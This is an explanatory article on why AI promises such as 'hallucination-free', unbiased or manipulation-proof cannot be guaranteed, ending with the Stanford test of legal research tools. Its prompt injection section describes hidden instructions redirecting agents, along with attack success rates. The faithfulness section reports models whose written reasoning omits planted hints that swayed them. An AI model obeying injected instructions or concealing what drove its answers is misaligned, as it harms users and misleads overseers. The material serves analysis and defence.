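# AI policy commitments that cannot be technically guaranteed

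## What it means to guarantee something about an AI system

Companies, public bodies and legislators make commitments about AI systems in policies, contracts, advertisements and laws. A commitment is a statement that a system will or will not do something. A contract for a customer-service chatbot might include the commitment "The assistant will not produce false information." To know that this is true, the company would need a settled definition of "false", a list of everything users might type, and a way to check every answer the system could give. It would also need to know that the system it checked is the one its customers will use next month. No company has all of this for a current assistant, partly because of how the technology works.

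### How a language model produces text

Most assistants run on a language model, a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a huge collection of documents until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the statements in that collection true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

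To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random draw, which explains why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely token.

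In practice the answers still vary. For its 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City, both of which are correct. The texts differed because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of its steps. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0; if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines wrote software that removes this effect and got 1,000 identical texts,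 though a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company could therefore promise repeatable answers, but that would not guarantee that the answers are true.

Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn, and this is another source of false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked for Kalai's birthday gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although it was told to reply only if it knew. The paper compares writing text with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. It proves that a model's error rate after the first stage of training is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task, provided that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. This holds even if the training documents contain no errors. If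 a fifth of the birthdays in those documents appear only once, one should expect false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions.

Researchers use the term hallucination for such output, which states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. OpenAI says hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. An assistant that replied "I don't know" to every question would comply with the clause, but nobody would buy it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. This is compatible with OpenAI's position, because the proof counts any mismatch between the model and a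 reference function as a hallucination, including declining to answer where the function supplies an answer.

No one can list all of a language model's possible inputs in advance. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which is a common order of magnitude, there are more than 10⁵⁴ possible inputs of only ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but real inputs still vary widely because users write in many languages, make typing errors, attach documents and refer back to earlier messages.

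### Three kinds of commitment

The clause about false information can take three forms. The figures here are only illustrative.

| Kind | The promise in that form | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute commitment | The assistant will not produce false information. | One false answer |
| Performance commitment | When two reviewers compare the assistant's answers to the 1,000 questions in Annex A with the product manual, at most 2% of the answers will contradict the manual. | A measured rate above 2% |
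| Process commitment | Every month two reviewers will compare 300 randomly chosen answers with the product manual, and the company will log and correct each error they find. | A month without a review, or an error missing from the log |

An absolute commitment uses words such as "never" or "always", and a single counterexample breaks it. A performance commitment limits a measured rate for stated tasks. The one in the table allows 20 wrong answers in 1,000 and does not cover questions outside the annex. A process commitment requires the company to carry out an activity, whatever the system outputs, so the company could keep it while the assistant got steadily worse.

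The monthly review is also a control, meaning a measure that is meant to keep a commitment and leaves evidence of having been carried out, in this case the log. Outsiders often lack such evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), external assessment of whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks remains limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

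### Proof, estimate and effort

People use the word "guarantee" for promises with very different grounds. A company may have a proof, a design that rules out the unwanted outcome, or an estimate from testing, or it may only be promising to try.

A proof is the strongest kind of guarantee, but it always comes with conditions. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a system meets a written specification, gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which also concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. One obstacle is size. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verification tool for language models, notes that researchers generally consider sound verification infeasible for models of this size.

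The other obstacle, which would remain even if computers were fast enough, is that a proof needs a specification, and nobody has a formal specification of the world. According to *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), one can prove that an output has a stated property given the inputs, such as that a score computed from a set of claims stays below a limit, but one cannot prove in this way that a diagnosis is correct. For the customer-service assistant, engineers could guarantee by design that every answer displays a link to a page of the manual, but not that the page supports the answer or that the manual is right.

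Testing an AI system gives an estimate of how it will behave. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification method for regulators based on such estimates, in which an examiner calculates, at a stated confidence level, whether a system stays within a risk threshold. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, but its result is only as reliable as the sampling of test cases. An estimate can support a performance commitment but not an absolute one, because a system that answers 1,000 questions correctly may still get the next one wrong. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that testing cannot provide formal guarantees, though critical systems still need it.

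A company can promise to try without any evidence about its system's outputs. "We work hard to prevent false answers" can be sincere, but a customer can check it only if the company specifies what work it does. The promise then becomes a process commitment.

### Differential privacy: a guarantee that holds

Some properties of AI systems do allow a proof. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a computation can reveal about any one record in its data. Let $M$ be a training procedure, $D$ a dataset, and $D'$ the same dataset with one record blanked out. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every such pair, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible results

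$$\Pr(M(D)\in S)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D')\in S)+\delta .$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, the trained model is much the same whether or not a particular record was in the training data. Engineers achieve this by capping each record's influence on training and adding random noise.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) announced VaultGemma, a small Google language model with this property. Its $\varepsilon$ is at most 2, its $\delta$ is about one in ten billion, and each protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, training on any one sequence can make a given result at most about 7.4 times more likely, apart from the tiny $\delta$. This limit holds for every question anyone could ask the model, because the proof concerns the training procedure and doesn't require a list of questions.

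VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has considerable gaps. It protects a single record, which is a stretch of text and not a person, and one person's details may appear in many records. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), specifies that repeated sequences count as separate records. Google tested the model on about a million passages drawn evenly from the training data and detected no memorised text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that occur at least five times in a large public text collection. The model completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for a related model without the privacy training. Neither result contradicts the guarantee, which does not cover frequently repeated text.

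Differential privacy also does not guarantee that a model's output is true, and may make it less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on new encyclopedia articles with and without differential privacy. On AI topics, automated scoring found support for 37.7% of claims from the model trained without it and 31.6% of claims from the model trained under the stricter of two privacy settings. Differential privacy also makes models less useful. Sinha and McKenna rated VaultGemma about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

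Other hazards lie outside the mathematics. A presentation of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists software bugs and hacked servers among them. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it "impossible" to re-identify anyone in a database. The differential privacy formula limits a change in probability, which is much weaker than making re-identification impossible.

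### Why absolute commitments fail

An absolute commitment about a current language model fails for at least one of four reasons: the commitment's key term has no agreed definition, the model's possible inputs are unbounded, the test is unreliable, or the system changes after testing.

The term "hallucination" illustrates the trouble with definitions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 research papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The choice of definition can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a model receives a passage stating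 that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true, but it fails a test of groundedness, which requires the supplied or cited source to support the output. A customer and a company could each use a reasonable definition and still disagree about whether the model hallucinated.

Because an AI system can receive an unlimited range of inputs, a correct answer to one question is weak evidence that it will answer similar questions correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in 136 groups of four closely related versions. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their chance of getting all four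 versions right, four times each, averaged 85.8%. The researchers had picked tasks that at least one earlier model failed, so the figures overstate the failure rate in ordinary use, but the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently is real. People seeking harmful answers widen that gap further, since users can sometimes get past safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

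Tests can contain errors. When Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of tasks that had already passed a check with human solvers, they threw out 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. Automated graders also make errors. Ramesh and colleagues compared theirs with human raters on whether a source supported each claim, and agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score from such a grader can still show which of two systems is better, but it is weak evidence that any single answer is free of error.

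Finally, the system that was tested may not be the one in use. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers can replace a model without notice while keeping its name. Kelly and colleagues had to leave one model out of their results because its provider had begun routing requests to its successor before the evaluation started. Even when the model stays the same, the software that runs it can affect test scores. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only that software moved scores by up to 16.6 points.

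### What auditors, regulators and courts decide

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what exactly a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. These questions help anyone who must judge a commitment, but auditors, regulators and courts make different decisions. An auditor decides whether the evidence meets set criteria and gives assurance, a conclusion at a stated level of confidence. An advertising regulator decides whether the company had substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold for a factual claim before making it. A court decides whether the company broke a promise or a legal duty to a particular person, and what it owes them.

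## Common policy clauses that promise more than can be checked

### Where the wording comes from

Many clauses about AI systems began as principles that officials or companies then copied into contracts. In July 2025, for example, a US executive order set out truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. In December, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, explains truth-seeking by stating that models "will be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information". *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys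 for other federal agencies, uses the same words but changes "will" to "must".

Templates spread such wording to people who had no part in drafting it. The Department of Energy requires its officers to insert its clause in contracts for several kinds of service involving AI, and contractors must pass it on to every subcontractor. GSA's draft would make a contractor responsible for the model developer's compliance even if the developer has not signed the contract. A reseller could therefore have to promise that a model is truthful without being able to inspect or retrain it.

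Lists of ethical ideals are another source of these clauses. The Energy Department's letter associates "trustworthy AI" with explainability, fairness, robustness, safety, privacy and security, and notes that federal buyers often require products to follow such principles. An ethics statement can leave these terms undefined, but when a contract uses them, someone has to decide whether the supplier complied.

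Sellers also compete on promises. Advertisements have called legal research tools "hallucination-free", and the facial recognition company IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias". A supplier who says only that its product reduces errors may look weak beside such rivals. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns readers about products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection, a kind of attack on AI systems, and recommends suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk.

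### Ten clauses and what one can measure instead

The table lists ten common clauses and the reasons each one fails: an undefined term, unlimited inputs, an unreliable test, or a system that changes after testing. The safety wording comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about a web browser in which an AI can click and type for the user. The infringement entry paraphrases the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

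| Clause | Published wording | Why it fails | What one can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | "Hallucination-free" (legal research tools) | Undefined term, unlimited inputs | Share of answers to a fixed set of questions that reviewers find false |
| Always grounded | "complete source attribution" (GSA) | Unreliable test | Share of sampled statements that the cited passage supports |
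| No bias | "zero gender or racial bias" (IntelliVision) | Undefined term, unlimited inputs | Error rate for each group on a named test set |
| Politically neutral | "a neutral, nonpartisan tool" (GSA) | Undefined term, unlimited inputs | Differences between answers to paired questions that differ only in the party or viewpoint |
| Explainable | "must summarize intermediary steps from data input to data output" (GSA) | Unreliable test | Whether the log shows each document fetched and each tool used |
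| Human review | "human review prior to finalization of AI-assisted decisions" (Department of Energy) | Undefined term, unreliable test | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Data removal | Deletion of "all copies, backups and derivatives" (GSA) | Undefined term, unreliable test | Whether named files are gone, and how often the model completes deleted records |
| No manipulation | "protect against adversarial manipulation" (Department of Energy) | Unlimited inputs, changing system | Share of attacks that succeed in a stated test |
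| No infringing output | Safeguards to prevent output that infringes copyright by reproducing training content (EU code) | Undefined term, unlimited inputs | Share of test prompts that produce long word-for-word matches with listed works |
| Safe | "help ensure ChatGPT Atlas can operate securely on your behalf" (OpenAI) | Undefined term, changing system | Number of incidents of listed kinds per month |

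Some of these clauses are less strict when read in full. GSA's draft obliges the contractor to "make commercial efforts to ensure", among other things, that the system "must be truthful". If a contractor spends heavily on accuracy and the system still gives a false answer, the contractor can cite "commercial efforts" and the government can cite "must be truthful". The outcome matters because a contractor that loses its contract for breaching the principles must also pay reasonable costs of shutting the system down.

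The Department of Energy's clause is better on accuracy. The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes to promote factual, grounded outputs", and it must document the subjects on which the system is less reliable. Both are process commitments, and an examiner could look for evidence of them. A few lines later, however, the contractor makes an absolute commitment that it "will ensure" default answers do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint.

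### Explainability

GSA's draft requires an AI system to summarise its intermediate steps, explain why it passed a request to a particular model, and list its sources. Ordinary software can log some of this, such as which documents the system fetched, but even a perfect log may not explain the answer. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies published guidance in 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They warn that an agent with documents to work from may still rely on what it learned in training. The output often gives no sign of this.

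A model's account of its reasons is weaker evidence than a log. The model writes the account token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the account matches the calculation that produced the answer.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers can test whether that working is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints to the answer. Some hints appealed to an opinion, for example, and others were in the question's metadata. In the 10,276 cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash did so 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. For one type of hint, the rate across all models was 35.5%. Young modelled the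 experiment on a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

These percentages depend on who or what judges faithfulness. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A contract that sets a minimum rate would also have to name the classification method.

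Whether the customer can see the model's working also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. The search cannot establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. Either way, a customer who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's effect.

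Planted hints are artificial, so the results might not apply to ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions without planting hints. For example, a model might answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. They concluded that leading models also give unfaithful reasoning in such cases. Examining a model's internal calculations does not yet solve the problem. In an experiment on the small model Qwen3-8B, *Would this change your answer?* found that tools for doing so gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

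Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that written reasoning can help people notice dangerous behaviour even when it is unfaithful to the internal calculation. A company could therefore promise to store the reasoning and have someone review it. It could also test explanations by experiment. If the stated reason for rejecting a loan application is low income, the company can raise the income in the application, run it again and see whether the decision changes. A contract can use the share of explanations that pass, as long as it also specifies which changes to try.

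### Human review

Organisations often respond to doubts about an AI system by promising that a person reviews every decision. This is a process commitment, and a company can technically keep it by having an employee approve every decision without examining it. Customers are likely to understand it as a promise that the reviewer will catch the errors. That promise is much harder to keep because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

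*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how doctors handle advice that comes with sources. The study's assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Corrections outnumbered new errors by nearly five to one, and only one doctor did worse with the assistant's help.

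When the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong, doctors who thought that none of the citations supported the assistant's answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so cases with apparent support may have been harder in other ways. But the difference is large, and it is evidence against the common idea that showing sources makes human review safe. Citations helped when the assistant was right. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer adopted the correct advice 76.9% of the time if they saw support for it and 34.0% if they did not.

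Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. A real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and it isn't clear whether this would make reviewers more or less alert.

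*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that adding explanations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raises trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. This is a problem for a clause that promises human review, because companies tend to want review most where checking is hard.

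A company can measure whether human review works. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to count the cases in which a person abandons a correct judgement after seeing a wrong output. This requires reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's, as the doctors in the dermatology experiment did. An easier method is to slip known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. A company could then promise a catch rate for planted errors instead of advertising its outputs as "reviewed by a human".

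AI agents pose a further problem because they can work faster than people can monitor them, as ASD's ACSC and its partners note. They recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting important records, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

### Resistance to manipulation

Attackers can hide instructions in emails, web pages or job applications, and an AI system that reads them may follow those instructions against the user's wishes. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Clauses that promise protection from manipulation cover it, even if their drafters didn't know about it.

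David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command where a website expects ordinary data. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a properly built query keeps commands and data separate. A language model has no such boundary and predicts the next token from all the text it is given, whether that text came from the system's owner or a stranger. Developers can train a model to prioritize the owner's instructions, or they can mark outside text as data, but David C thinks these measures only reduce the risk and that it is very possible nobody will ever eliminate it.

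Developers have made similar statements. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It added that the nature of the problem makes it challenging to offer "deterministic security guarantees", which are guarantees that hold every time. OpenAI had just updated its browser agent because its own testers had found a new class of attacks. Tests run before that discovery would not have covered those attacks, and any run before the update would have measured a different system.

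Six national cyber agencies, including ASD's ACSC and CISA, are more pessimistic still. In joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, they write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of an AI agent's security "nearly impossible". They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Even so, defences have measurably improved. In July 2026 Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 5. Professional testers attacked it in 129 browser scenarios, making ten attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 31.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none did. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented this in its headline as a possible solution to the whole problem,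 but also reported a separate test in which attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users will face. If $p$ is the true rate, the chance of seeing no success in 129 scenarios is $(1-p)^{129}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 2.3%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the scenarios were not a random sample and attackers invent new methods. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and tests its models against attackers who adapt.

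A clause that limits the success rate of attacks must also specify whether to count it per attempt or per scenario. In Anthropic's coding test, with an added safeguard that screens incoming content, only 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in four of them, or 10%. A customer who faces a persistent attacker needs the per-scenario rate, but a supplier would naturally quote the lower per-attempt rate.

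The success rate of attacks can depend as much on the test as on the model. Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards in one browser test, and 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8 in a later one. The two tests used different attacks, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean the newer model was worse. A promise that "fewer than 10% of attacks succeed" therefore cannot be checked unless it names the test.

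Limits outside the model can support a stronger promise. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend "constraints and guardrails that agents cannot override". This is an ordinary requirement for the software around a language model, though it sounds impossible for the model itself. If an email assistant has no access to the payment system, no hidden instruction can make it send money through that system. David C recommends this approach and mentions the rule that a model processing an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider. An examiner can check permissions directly, but the promise covers only the actions those permissions block. An assistant without payment access could still write a misleading summary of a malicious email.

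### Infringing output

Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. Even VaultGemma, which was trained to protect privacy, did this with some frequently repeated passages. Popular books, song lyrics and widely used code are an obvious risk because many copies of them are online.

A company can reduce such copying with an output filter. A simple version keeps an index of protected works and blocks any answer that shares a run of, say, 50 words with one of them. The company can test the filter by prompting the model with the openings of indexed works and counting the long matches that get through. But the filter will miss text copied from a work missing from the index, as well as a copy with every fortieth word changed, since no run of 50 words would match. A shorter limit would catch more copies but also block more lawful quotations and stock phrases.

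No filter can determine whether an answer infringes copyright. Infringement depends on how much of the protected expression the answer takes, whether the user has a licence or an exception applies, and which country's law governs the case. The same paragraph could be lawful in one customer's book review and infringing in another's anthology. A supplier can promise that its filter blocks passages of a stated length that match a stated index of texts, but to guarantee "no infringing output" it would have to predict how courts will rule on answers the model has not yet written.

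Some suppliers promise to cover the cost of infringement instead. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that it would defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the assistants' output, and pay any resulting judgments or settlements, if the customers had used the built-in filters. Microsoft can keep that commitment even if the model copies something, and a customer can tell whether Microsoft has paid.

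## "Hallucination-free" legal research tools

### What the vendors claimed

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Lawyers subscribe to their databases of court decisions, statutes and commentary. In 2023 both companies began selling AI assistants that answer legal questions in prose and cite sources. That same year, a New York court sanctioned lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, so customers had reason to ask whether the new tools would invent cases too.

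When LexisNexis announced its assistant, Lexis+ AI, in May 2023, its executive Jeff Pfeifer said that no generative AI platform is "hallucination-free", according to the ABA Journal's *LexisNexis announces new generative artificial intelligence platform*. But in October, LexisNexis launched the product with a claim of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Strictly, this covers only linked citations, but the headline of LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) turned it into a promise of hallucination-free answers.

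LexisNexis vice president Serena Wellen acknowledged the limits of the company's claim in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, writing that "our promise is not perfection" and that no such tool is 100% accurate. In the next sentence she advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Other vendors made broader claims. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, advertised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoids hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), from Stanford and Yale, collected these statements and found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for them. They then tested the tools.

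### How retrieval works and where it fails

The vendors based their claims on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They publish few details of their own systems, but a typical one works like this:

1. The company splits its documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places passages with similar content close together.
2. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and fetches the closest passages, often with the help of a keyword search.
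3. The software filters the passages and adds the best ones to the model's prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer, token by token, and the software links the documents it cites.

The model can now copy the year of a decision from a document it is given instead of relying on memory, but errors can enter at every step.

The software may fetch the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool offered a real decision by a different judge, in a case brought by a man named William Luther. The researchers suspect the embeddings matched on "Luther" and "judge". Finding the right document can also take legal reasoning. When given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, one Thomson Reuters tool fetched articles about dismissing bankruptcy and patent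 cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence.

A document can also be relevant but out of date. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars from *Arturo D.* as current law, citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned the rule. Searching by text similarity does little to prevent this error, because a court that abolishes a rule usually describes it at length.

The model can misread a source even when the right passage is in its prompt. Westlaw's assistant wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but in the cited passage the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced. In several other answers, it stated the opposite of what a court had decided.

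The causes of hallucinations differed between products. Magesh and colleagues judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's assistant, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Better retrieval would therefore not have prevented most of Westlaw's hallucinations.

### True answers and supported answers

An answer can be grounded in its source and still be false, the reverse of the Sherlock Holmes example in the first section. Suppose a lawyer asks which standard US federal courts apply to state restrictions on abortion. A tool that gives the "undue burden" standard and accurately cites *Casey* would be grounded but wrong, because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs* in 2022. Courts now apply rational-basis review, which is more lenient towards the state.

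| | The cited case supports the sentence | The cited case does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True sentence | "Courts apply rational-basis review", citing *Dobbs* | "Courts apply rational-basis review", citing *Miranda* |
| False sentence | "Courts apply the undue burden standard", citing *Casey* | "Courts apply the undue burden standard", citing *Miranda* |

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains false information or falsely asserts that a source supports it. By that definition, only the top-left answer is free of hallucination. But all four answers link to a real case, so they would all satisfy LexisNexis's promise if "hallucination-free" means only that the case exists. Software can come close to guaranteeing this by looking up each citation in the database and deleting those it cannot find, but that guarantee would be of little help to a lawyer who wants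 to know what the law is.

A real case that does not support the statement it is cited for may be more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer can expose an invented case with one search but has to read the real one to find the error. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" they give. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether a source is valid authority for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court, as well as whether it supports the statement.

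### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the test, so that they could not pick questions to suit a result. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Seventy depended on a place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One false-premise question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

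The researchers pasted each question into each tool by hand and scored the answers themselves. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its key statements. Another researcher scored 48 of the answers without seeing the original scores and agreed on 85.4% of them.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
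|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers when it had no access to a legal database, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to have reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate mainly because it left so many questions unanswered or without sources, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

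The study did not originally include Westlaw's assistant because, according to Magesh and colleagues, Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The first version, in May 2024, instead covered Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. Thomson Reuters, in *AI on Trial*, objected that it had not designed this product for research into cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he meant the Westlaw product. These were fair criticisms. Thomson Reuters says it offered access to the Westlaw product in the days before publication, but the researchers say the offer came afterwards. They tested it in late May, and it hallucinated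 about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters then disputed the new figure. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", which would still leave about one answer in ten inaccurate. Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and wrote that their rate does not estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. They wanted to know whether RAG had solved the problem, and a set of hard questions is enough to test that.

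LexisNexis used the Stanford study as advertising. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* compares Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which was less than a third as accurate.

These rates describe earlier versions of the tools. Lexis+ AI's answers changed while the researchers were testing it, and LexisNexis released a second version soon afterwards. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study does not cover LexisNexis's newer assistant Protégé or the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025.

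### Tests since 2024

In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested four products on 200 legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product each came from. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the legal products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80%. All four scored higher than a group of lawyers working without generative AI. The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was in citing relevant and valid sources, on which they averaged six points more.

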